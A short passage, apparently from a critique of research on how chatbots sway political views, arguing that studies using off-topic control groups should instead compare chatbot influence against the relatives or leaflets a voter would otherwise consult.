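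Another gap is the lack of comparison with the sources that chatbots replace. A control group that chats about travel shows what happens when people hear no political argument. In ordinary life, a voter who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal might otherwise have asked a relative or read a leaflet that was no more balanced. The chatbot's influence is then the difference between the view she forms with its help and the view she would have formed from those other sources.
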